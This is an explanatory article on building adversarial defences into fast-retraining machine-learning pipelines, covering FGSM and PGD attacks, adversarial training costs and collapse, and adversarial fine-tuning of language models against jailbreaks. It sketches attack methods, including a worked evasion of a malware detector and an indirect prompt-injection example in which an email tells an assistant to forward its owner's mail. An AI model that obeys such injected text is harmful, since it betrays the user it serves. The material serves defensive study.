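# Building adversarial defences into fast machine-learning release pipelines

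## How models are released and how they are attacked

The world keeps changing after a machine-learning model is trained, so a spam filter or fraud detector that fitted last year's data does worse on this year's. Many companies therefore retrain their models on a schedule and use software to automate the steps from raw data to live service. This practice is called machine-learning operations, or MLOps, and the sequence of automated steps is an MLOps pipeline. Adversarial machine learning is a separate field that studies deliberate attacks on models and the defences against them. Both fields are relevant when someone has a reason to fool a model that its owner replaces every week or every day. Any defence for such a model has to be part of the pipeline, and it takes up time there.

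### One model, from data to release

Suppose a security company runs a malware detector and retrains it every week. The detector is a model that takes measurements of a file and classifies the file as harmless or malicious. The steps below follow Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to building machine-learning pipelines.

The pipeline first collects the week's newly labelled files, cleans them and splits them into training, validation and test sets. Before training, an automatic check compares the data with the expected format. If a measurement is missing or has values it should not have, the pipeline stops and people investigate. If the format is fine but the statistics have shifted, the shift is a reason to retrain. Training then produces a candidate model. To pass testing, it must beat the production model on data that neither has seen, perform consistently across segments of the data (for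 the detector, perhaps across file types), and work with the servers and interfaces that will run it.

A candidate that passes goes into a model registry, a store of past and present versions with a record of how the team made each one. The pipeline releases it from there, often to a small share of real traffic before the rest (a canary release), and monitoring software tracks its live predictions. The loop starts again on a schedule, or when a batch of new data arrives, measured performance drops, the inputs drift, or someone starts it by hand.

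The tests in this loop show that the candidate does well on naturally occurring files, but none of them involves an attacker.

The automation comes from ordinary software engineering, where it is called CI/CD. Under continuous integration (CI), automated tests run on each change to the code. Under continuous delivery (CD), a change that passes can go to production at once. Google Cloud adds continuous training, the automatic retraining of models, which has no counterpart in other software, and notes that CI now has to test data and models as well as code. Teams that do these steps by hand release a new model only a couple of times a year. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes pipelines for language models as having the same structure, with the data, model and evaluation blocks swapped for versions that suit language models.

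### What fast delivery means

"Agile" delivery, in this setting, means that changes are small, frequent and easy to reverse. The usual yardsticks come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade. It now uses five measures, which Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines as follows:

- **Change lead time:** the time a change takes to get from version control, where a developer commits it, into production.
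- **Deployment frequency:** how often a team deploys, either as a count per week or month or as the gap between one deployment and the next.
- **Failed deployment recovery time:** how long a team needs to recover when a deployment goes wrong and somebody has to step in at once.
- **Change fail rate** (often "change failure rate"): the share of deployments that need immediate intervention afterwards, usually a rollback or a quick repair.
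- **Deployment rework rate:** the share of deployments that nobody planned and that happen because of an incident in production.

Lead time, frequency and recovery time measure throughput, and the two rates measure instability. Older texts list only four measures and define recovery time differently. According to Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026), DORA replaced "mean time to recover" in 2023 because that measure combined failures caused by a release with events such as a data-centre outage. DORA added the rework rate in 2024.

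DORA recommends improving all five metrics by making each change smaller, since small changes are easier to understand, move through the pipeline and recover from. Its surveys also find that fast teams tend to be stable, though this finding is about software delivery in general, not defences against attack.

Lead time and change fail rate are awkward to apply when the change is a retrained model. Lead time normally starts at a commit, but a scheduled retraining has none. The nearest equivalent is the moment the trigger fires, so lead time then includes the training run. Change fail rate counts only failures that make someone intervene. If attackers learn to evade a detector and nobody notices, it can stay in production for months without raising the rate.

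### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is usually small enough that a person would not notice it or would not care. The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and two co-workers at Google published in 2014:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the truth. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each feature of the input, how the loss changes when that feature increases slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, as +1 or −1. The attacker then moves every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. The amount ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one feature. The attack changes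 only the input, unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the model's weights and reduce the loss.

A toy version of the malware detector has three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a score z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.3. The probability that the file is malicious is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the detector raises an alarm above 50%. A malicious file with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) scores 0.4, which gives 60% and an alarm. The gradient of the loss at that point is about (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40), so the signs are (−1, +1, −1). Moving each feature by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign changes the features to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). The altered file scores −0.2, which gives 45% and no alarm.

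The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (2 + 3 + 1). That sum grows with the number of features, which is the main reason *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives for why adversarial examples exist. With 300 features of the same average weight instead of three, an ε of 0.001 would lower the score just as much, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its changes to the score mostly cancel. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

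Attackers face practical limits on how they can alter an input. A pixel in an 8-bit image must stay between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the method therefore clips any value that the step pushes outside this range. A malware author has to make sure the altered file still runs.

FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network, so it suits jobs that call for many adversarial examples, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out. It is also a weak test. For a simple model like the toy detector, the single step is the worst possible change within the budget, but for a deep network it only approximates that change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its inventors designed it for speed, not to find the smallest change that works, and reports that taking several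 smaller steps under the same ε works better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack that repeats steps in this way.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the threat model

A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that a named attack has altered within a named budget. Goodfellow and his co-workers trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.4%, but its robust accuracy against FGSM with ε = 0.25 was 1%. Robust accuracy can only be interpreted alongside the attack and budget, because a larger ε or a better attack will usually lower it. A team that tests only with FGSM may therefore overestimate its model's robustness.

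The choice of attack and budget depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, sorts attackers' aims into three groups: making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information from it. A short threat model for the malware detector might be that the attacker wants one particular file to pass, can change the file in any way that leaves it working, and can submit files and see the verdicts, but has never seen the model's weights.

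The last clause of that statement makes it a black-box threat model, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond the answers it returns. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. Many cases fall between the two. FGSM as written needs white-box access, because the attacker cannot compute the gradient without the model.

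Few real attackers have full knowledge of the model they are attacking. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical and justify white-box testing as a way of measuring the worst case. But keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer between models, so an attacker can build them against his own model and try them on someone else's. In one of the handwriting experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made for one network produced a 40.9% error rate on another. Models with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same altered input, which suggests that retraining weekly on fresh data will not, by itself, stop an attack that worked the week before.

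Adversarial training, input checks and robustness gates mainly defend against attacks on a finished model's inputs. Two other kinds of attack need their own defences. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model is faulty. In model extraction, the attacker steals the model's design or weights, often by querying it many times.

### Attacks on language models

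A language model takes text as input, and text has no natural ε, or limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a page of added text may look harmless. Attacks on language models therefore look different, but they are still inputs written to make the model misbehave.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because an application combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and sometimes other material, such as a web page or an email to be summarised, into a single input. The model cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read later. For example, an email assistant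 might open a message that tells it to forward the owner's recent correspondence to a stranger, and the owner may never see that instruction.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it is trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user, and the target is the developer's restrictions on the model's output. An email containing injected instructions can do harm through ordinary actions, like forwarding a message, so a filter that looks only for forbidden content will tend to miss it.

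For both, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Like robust accuracy, it depends on which attacks the testers used and how hard they tried.

### Where a defence can attach

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists security measures for each stage of the pipeline. The measures relevant to hostile inputs appear in three places.

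| Place in the pipeline | Example of a defence | What it consumes | How often the team pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial training: the model learns from attacked inputs | Training time | Once per retraining |
| Test before release | A robustness gate that attacks the candidate and can block it | Lead time | Once per candidate |
| Live serving | Input checks, filters, limits on queries | Response time | On every request |

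The last column matters as much as the third. If an input check takes 20 milliseconds and the service handles a million requests a day, the check uses about five and a half hours of computation daily, regardless of how often the team retrains. An adversarial training run may use far more computation than an ordinary one, but the yearly total depends on whether the team retrains monthly (12 runs) or daily (365 runs).

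An entry in one column can also affect another. Longer training delays every later step and so adds to lead time, unless the run finishes overnight with hours to spare, in which case the only added cost is hardware. A check in live serving doesn't add to lead time on most days, but the check is itself software or another model, and its own updates need to be tested and released.

### Why retraining makes defence harder, and easier

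Each retraining produces a new model, and nobody knows how robust it is until someone attacks it. An engineer can read a small code change line by line, but a retrained neural network may differ from its predecessor in every weight, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. Retraining takes little effort but may have large effects, so it fits poorly with the agile idea of a small change.

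An update that makes a model more robust on average can still let some attacks succeed where they previously failed. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, found this when they replaced older image classifiers with more robust ones. They call these new failures robustness negative flips and measure them as a share of all test inputs. Suppose the old model withstands attack on 600 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 640. If only 570 of the original 600 are among the 640, there are 30 flips, a rate of 3%.

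To count the flips, a team must attack each model afresh, because an image is safe only if no altered version within the budget fools the model. Replaying last week's stored attacks will miss some flips. Angioni and colleagues mostly studied replacing one network design with another, which is a bigger change than a week of new data. Their work gives teams a reason to check for flips after a routine retraining, but it does not show how many to expect.

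Human review is poorly suited to this pace. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a release process in which automated evaluations and manual reviews must both approve a model, which seems workable for monthly releases. OpenSSF warns that rapid updates leave less room for manual security review and asks for automated checks on every iteration, which is probably the only option for daily releases. *Towards Secure MLOps* also notes that pressure to ship quickly often means security gets too little attention, and a slow check is an obvious thing to cut when a release is late.

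The same speed helps the defender once an attack is known. Suppose a new way of evading the malware detector becomes public on a random day. A company that releases twice a year, with no unscheduled releases, will wait three months on average for its next release, while one that releases weekly will wait half a week. The weekly company still has to notice the attack, collect and label examples of it, and check that the repaired model has not got worse elsewhere, but it can put the fix into production through a process it already uses every week. It can also go back to an earlier version if the fix causes problems, provided that version is not vulnerable to the same attack.

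## Adversarial training in a regular retraining job

In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked examples with their correct labels. This changes only the model's weights, so a hardened model answers requests as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. All the extra computation happens during training.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as the budget allows. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write this as a min-max objective, a formulation they credit to Aleksander Madry and co-workers:

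min_θ E₍x,y₎ [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the model and E for the average over examples x with labels y. The perturbation δ can be anything in the set Δ, which usually contains every change of at most ε to each feature. The inner maximum is over the attacker's choice of δ, and the outer minimum is over the trainer's choice of θ.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training job runs an attack to get an approximate answer. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this update K times:

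δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

Each repetition is a small FGSM step of size α, after which the clip operation pulls back any feature that has left the budget. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests finished models with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. For an 8-bit image, this means changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, in steps of 2. Four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. The remaining steps let the attack correct pixels that it first moved the wrong way, because it recomputes the gradient at every step, whereas FGSM computes it only once.

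For one batch of training data, the job does the following:

1. Load the examples and their labels.
2. Set δ for each example to zero or to a random value within the budget.
3. Run the model forward on x + δ, run the gradient back to the input, and update δ. Repeat this K times with the weights frozen.
4. Clip x + δ so that every feature keeps a legal value.
5. Run the model forward on the attacked examples, run the gradient back to the weights, and update the weights.

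Each batch needs new attacks because the attacks depend on the model's weights, which change after every batch, so a team cannot generate the attacked examples once and store them with the training data. Language models need a different version of the inner attack, since text has no natural ε.

### What the attack steps cost

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per batch. K-step PGD adds K more pairs of passes, for a total of K + 1 pairs, so a one-step attack needs two. If an ordinary retraining job takes 4 hours and the number of epochs (full passes through the training data) stays the same, ten-step PGD should take 11 × 4 = 44 hours and a one-step method 8 hours. The 8-hour job can still run overnight. The 44-hour job is too long for daily releases on the same hardware but could fit a weekly schedule.

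Measured ratios are smaller for two reasons. An attack step needs only the gradient for the input, so well-written code can skip computing the gradients for the weights, which is roughly a third of the work in a normal training step. Some of the 4 hours also goes on loading data, saving checkpoints and validating the model, which take the same time however many steps the attack has.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty methods of adversarial training under the same conditions. They did not time ordinary training, but their figures allow an estimate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, training against plain FGSM took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 7,027. The paper does not give the number of PGD steps. If there were ten, the nine extra steps took about 560 seconds each, and subtracting one step's time from the FGSM total leaves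 about 1,440 seconds for ordinary training. If there were seven, the estimate is about 1,160 seconds.

On this estimate, PGD training takes five to six times as long as ordinary training, and FGSM training takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. The 4-hour job would take 20 to 24 hours with PGD. These ratios may differ on other hardware, but they do not seem to depend much on image size. On Tiny-ImageNet, where each run takes about four times as long, PGD again takes 3.5 times as long as FGSM.

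### Cheaper ways to train

Most research on speeding up adversarial training tries to reduce the number of attack steps. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed a method that computes the gradients for the weights and the input in a single backward pass. It uses the first to update the model and the second to update the perturbation, then repeats the same batch with the new perturbation. The attack adds almost no computation, and training makes fewer passes over the whole data set to compensate for the repeats.

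A year later Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter added a random start to FGSM, which had a poor reputation as a training attack. Their method, FGSM-RS, first moves each feature by a random amount within the budget and then takes one gradient step. Models trained this way often resisted PGD as well.

Later one-step methods mostly change the starting point or add a term to the loss. N-FGSM draws its random start from a wider range than the perturbation budget and leaves out the clipping. FGSM-PGI starts from gradient information saved earlier in training. GradAlign penalises the model when nearby inputs have gradients in different directions, and NuAT penalises it when its outputs change too much under perturbation. LIET, published in 2025, removes label information during training.

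Papers on these methods are hard to compare because each used its own network, training schedule and sometimes extra data. Pan and Yao rewrote all of the methods in one codebase to remove these differences. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, with every method for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser and no outside data, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks, and the ± figure is the standard deviation across seeds.

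| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 1,996 s |
| Gradient reuse | 75.2% | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 1,941 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 2,937 s |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 2,943 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 5,612 s |
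| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 7,027 s |

LIET scores within half a point of the best method and takes 37% as long to train. N-FGSM scores 2.7 points below the best method and takes 28% as long. If the estimate above for ordinary training holds, the 4-hour job would take 7 to 9 hours with LIET and 5 to 7 hours with N-FGSM.

The last two rows differ only by weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. Averaging added about a minute and raised robust accuracy by 6 points, more than the gap between most of the recent one-step methods. The one-step methods in the benchmark also use averaging, so the last row is the fair comparison. Pan and Yao are two of the inventors of LIET, so an independent rerun of their public code would make the ranking more convincing.

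### How a retraining can fail silently

Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of nearly all robust accuracy while a model trains against a one-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM, and its robust accuracy on held-out images, measured with ten-step PGD, fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The model continued to resist the FGSM attack it was training on, so nothing in the training log looked wrong.

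Clean accuracy rises during the collapse. In one of Pan's experiments, two of four runs collapsed and finished with clean accuracy of about 92.5%, while the two healthy runs reached 79% to 80%. Under AutoAttack, the collapsed models classified about 7.5% of images correctly and the healthy ones about 51%. A pipeline that promotes the candidate with the higher clean accuracy would therefore choose a collapsed model.

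The large spreads in the benchmark table show that results depend heavily on the random seed. ELLE's three runs average 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3, which would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. A researcher who saw a result near 3% would discard it and start again, but an unattended weekly job uses a new seed each time and releases the resulting model.

The benchmark also understates the risk for a job that simply saves its final weights, because it keeps the checkpoint that did best against PGD on 1,000 held-out images. Plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 20 in all three of Pan's runs, and without checkpoint selection and weight averaging it would have scored much lower than the 37% in the table.

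### Why the collapse happens

Researchers have offered several explanations, which may describe different parts of the same process. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, collects three from earlier work: training produces "adversarial" examples that don't work against the model, the network learns shortcuts that only look like robustness, and it memorises particular training patterns too strongly.

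Teymourian and colleagues add that the model overfits to the size of the attack. Their network trained with plain FGSM classified 91% of images correctly when FGSM moved each pixel by 5/255, but only 38% when it moved them by 3/255, a weaker attack. The model had learned to resist changes close to the size used in training but remained vulnerable to smaller ones. PGD exploits this weakness because it takes smaller steps, and the same network scored almost zero against it at both sizes.

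The SORA method varies the step size. It estimates how sharply the loss curves around the training examples, shortens the maximum step when the curvature is high, and draws a random step below that maximum for each pixel. The estimate uses only gradients that one-step training already computes. SORA achieves about the same robust accuracy as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and does better on harder data.

Zhao and colleagues tested which examples make training collapse. They sorted each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in the right answer, then doubled the attack budget for one group at a time. Training tended to collapse when the stronger attacks fell on low-confidence examples, most of which the model already misclassified, but not when they fell on high-confidence ones. Their method therefore gives low-confidence examples a smaller budget, down to 4/255, and high-confidence examples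 a larger one, up to 12/255.

On CIFAR-10, their model reached 59.3% accuracy against 50-step PGD, about 4 points better than the next best method they tested. Under AutoAttack it reached 48.1%, slightly below FGSM-PGI's 48.6%. Most of the lead was therefore specific to PGD, and a team that compared training methods with PGD alone would have picked one that did slightly worse under AutoAttack.

Pan's explanation is that training doesn't correct the weights once they start to drift, because the loss hardly changes as they move. He measured the model along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. The running average of the weights moves much more slowly, and in the same experiment it kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse.

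### A check that runs during training

At the end of each epoch, Pan's training job attacks 1,000 held-out images with ten-step PGD. If accuracy on these images is more than 8 points below the best value so far, the job replaces the current weights with their running average and continues. All four CIFAR-10 runs with this rule stayed robust and averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching PGD training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest of the faster one-step methods.

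The check adds about a tenth to the computation in a training epoch. Ten attack steps on 1,000 images, plus a final test, take about 11,000 image passes, while an epoch of one-step training on 49,000 images takes 98,000. Many training jobs already run such a test to choose the best checkpoint, and for them the check adds no computation.

A three-step PGD test failed completely in Pan's experiment, showing robust accuracy rising to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the model. The range for a workable threshold is also narrow, because healthy runs dipped by at most 6.5 points and collapsing runs by at least 9.6 in their first bad epoch. With a threshold of 10 instead of 8, the same run was reset one epoch later, to an average that the collapse had already damaged, and ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. A team with different data would have to find its own threshold from several healthy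 runs.

Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence. Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset cannot save plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. One of his collapsed models passed the check with 59% on the held-out images, although its test-set accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to about 26%. Similarly, ELLE's results in the benchmark varied by only 3.5 points under ten-step PGD but by 25.3 under AutoAttack. The check catches the common kind of collapse early enough to save the run, but the finished candidate still needs a stronger test before release.

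Teymourian and colleagues get an even earlier warning by comparing the gradient's direction at the start and end of the attack step. When the two directions no longer align, the loss surface has become too curved for a one-step attack to work. In their FGSM run, alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before robust accuracy visibly dropped. Measuring alignment needs no extra passes, so a job can log it for every batch and use the PGD check to confirm an alarm.

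### Larger images and harder data

CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and few companies have data that looks like them. The 2026 papers go somewhat further, with mixed results.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images twice as wide as CIFAR-10's, the benchmark's PGD training with averaging took almost 8 hours and reached 19.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET reached 19.9% in 3.2 hours and N-FGSM 18.8% in 2.3 hours. The time saving therefore holds on this larger task, but the ranking of methods is less stable. NuAT, the best one-step method in the CIFAR-10 table, fell to 10.2%, and GradAlign took longer than PGD. Memory can also be a constraint, since FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB on the graphics card, four times as much as LIET.

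Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA and N-FGSM on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, and PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue. On ImageNet-100, SORA classified 57.3% of clean images and 18.6% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 49.4% and 15.5% for N-FGSM. The gap was much larger on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM, which is stable on CIFAR-10, fell to 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 35.5%.

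N-FGSM used its usual settings in that comparison. With a smaller attack step, it did much better on PathMNIST, reaching 37.1% accuracy against ten-step PGD, but its CIFAR-10 result fell from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's accuracy against PGD on PathMNIST also ranged from 20% to 47% depending on its settings.

A team that retrains on new data should check each run for a collapse, even if the method worked in last year's trial. Settings that avoid a collapse on one data set can fail on another, and a production data set changes a little every week. It is unknown whether this gradual drift is enough to cause a collapse.

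These experiments all use image classifiers that are small by current standards. The results provide little evidence of how the methods would perform on a fraud detector's transaction records or a malware detector's file measurements.

### What the model loses

A ResNet-18 trained normally classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With PGD training and weight averaging, it gets 82.4% right, so its error rate on normal inputs more than triples. For many products this would be a bigger problem than the longer training run, because every user sees the extra errors, even when nobody is attacking.

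Clean accuracy falls further as the perturbation budget ε grows. SORA's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% when trained with ε = 4/255, 79.9% with 8/255 and 67.7% with 16/255. A team can therefore keep more accuracy by assuming a weaker attacker, and it should choose ε based on its threat model instead of copying 8/255 from research papers.

A method that seems to avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on one dataset may not avoid it on harder data. GAT, another one-step method in the benchmark, had 85.1% clean accuracy and 49.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy of 57.3% was one of the highest, but its robust accuracy was only 11.3%.

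Adversarial training also improves robustness only to attacks like those used in training. The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in Δ, so it does not directly train the model to resist others. In the SORA experiments, the accuracy of a network trained with PGD at 8/255 fell gradually as the attack grew stronger, from 63% under PGD at 5/255 to 46% at 9/255 and 17% at 17/255. An attacker can also make other kinds of changes, such as rotating an image or covering part of it, and high accuracy within the pixel budget does not show that the model can handle them.

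This problem is severe for the malware detector. An attacker might add thousands of bytes that never run, and a limit of ε on the change to each measurement describes that poorly. Adversarial training can help only if the inner attack makes the changes that malware authors make, and each of these may take much longer to generate than a gradient step.

### Fitting the work into the schedule

The simplest arrangement is to run a one-step method in every retraining job, with the PGD check on. With enough hardware, the team can also train with several different seeds in parallel and keep the most robust model. By the benchmark's figures, three N-FGSM runs take 5,822 seconds of computing in total, less than one PGD run. If half of all runs collapsed, as in Pan's unprotected experiment, and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in eight.

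Another option is to start from last week's robust model and train it briefly on the new data. Cutting ten-step PGD training from 100 epochs to ten would reduce the time from 44 hours to 4.4, roughly the length of the ordinary job. However, the benchmark and Pan's experiments trained each model from scratch, so they do not show how much robustness survives a series of weekly updates. Pan also found that a collapse takes only a fifth of an epoch, so even a very short run against a one-step attack is long enough to ruin the model. His late reset failed because it returned to damaged weights, which suggests that one bad release could spoil all the releases that build on it. A team that tries this should keep an older, thoroughly tested model and occasionally retrain from scratch to check whether the updated model has fallen behind.

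Hardening only some releases saves the most computing but leaves the others exposed. If a daily pipeline hardens its Sunday model and replaces it with an ordinary one on Monday, an attacker who fails on Sunday can try again the next day. Ordinary models have almost no resistance to attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their handwriting classifier. Hardening some releases works better if each hardened model stays in production until the next one is ready, which in practice means releasing less often.

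A separate hardening job can take as long as it needs without holding up the daily pipeline, but it requires its own machines and leaves the production model with older data. If each run takes 44 hours and the next begins at once, the newest data in the production model is between about two and four days old. With 24-hour runs, it is between one and two days old. That is probably acceptable for a street-sign classifier but much less so for a spam filter, where last night's messages may be the ones that matter. A spam-filter team could use the slow job to produce a new robust model every week and update it briefly each day, though the daily updates would carry the same untested risk as any other short run from an earlier model.

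## Adversarial fine-tuning of language models between releases

Training a large language model from scratch for every release would cost too much, so developers usually harden an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The min-max objective used for image classifiers also applies to language models, but its inner step, finding the most harmful input, is slow for text.

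### Why searching for attack text is slow

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD cannot adjust a token slightly as it can a pixel's brightness. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 to a prompt has about 10⁹⁰ combinations to choose from.

Search programs test many candidate prompts and keep those that make a harmful answer more likely. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to compute one attack. R2D2, a training method that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built on GCG, uses several shortcuts but still requires 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per attacked example.

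### Attacking the embeddings instead

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues start with a harmful request x and a harmful answer ŷ that the attacker wants, and repeat this update ten times:

δ ← δ + α·sign(∇ log f_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ))

Here E(x) stands for the embeddings of the request and δ for the change to them. The budget for each token is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The training job then adjusts the weights θ to minimise a loss with three parts:

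−E[log f_θ(y | E(x) + δ)] + E[log f_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ)] − E[log f_θ(yᵤ | xᵤ)]

The first part makes a safe answer y, such as a short refusal, more likely under attack. The second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ), because Mazeika and colleagues found that without them a model may refuse every prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. A variant, CAPO, leaves out the ordinary conversations and uses a loss that discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour.

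Each attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570. Over a whole training run, R2D2 made 165.6 million passes and CAPO made 553,000, so the paper claims a 299-fold reduction. It reports 234,000 passes for CAT, but the stated number and size of the batches imply about a million, which would be a reduction of about 170-fold. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without the attack, the model became no more robust.

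*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for working with embeddings: finding strong jailbreak text takes a lot of compute, while PGD is fast. But most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text, so a model can learn to resist them and remain vulnerable to prompts a person could type.

### Mixing in real attack text

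*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack. In half of the training batches, the job rewrites the harmful request in one of 40 persuasive styles, which takes little compute, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B. "Any attack succeeds" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one tested attack worked. "Harmless requests answered" comes from XSTest, which uses 250 harmless requests to test for excessive refusal. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversational answers, here out of 100. GPU-hours are the reported training time multiplied by the number of graphics cards.

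| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no hardening | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 | none |
| R2D2 (GCG text) | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 | 128 (A100) |
| CAT (embeddings only) | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.7 | 13 (A100) |
| Rewritten text only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 | 6 (A100) |
| Mixed | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 | 8 (A100) |
| Mixed, plus some GCG text | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 | 16 (H200) |
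| Qwen2.5-32B, no hardening | 100% | 98.8% | 85.4 | none |
| CAT (embeddings only) | 82.5% | 42.0% | 72.4 | 23 (H200) |
| Mixed | 7.5% | 47.2% | 70.3 | 10.5 (H200) |

Neither ingredient works well alone, but the two together leave far fewer weaknesses. The mixed run on the 32-billion-parameter model cost an estimated $53. Adding GCG text to the Zephyr run halved the number of attacks that still succeeded, but training took nearly eight times as long on the same type of card (16 hours rather than 2.1) and the model refused more often.

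A version of the mixed method that needed less compute generated all the attacks in advance, using the original model. The share of requests with at least one successful attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr, and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The paper's main table gives 15% instead of 12.5%, a difference of one request in 40.) Stored attacks become less useful for training as the model's weights change, as they do in image training.

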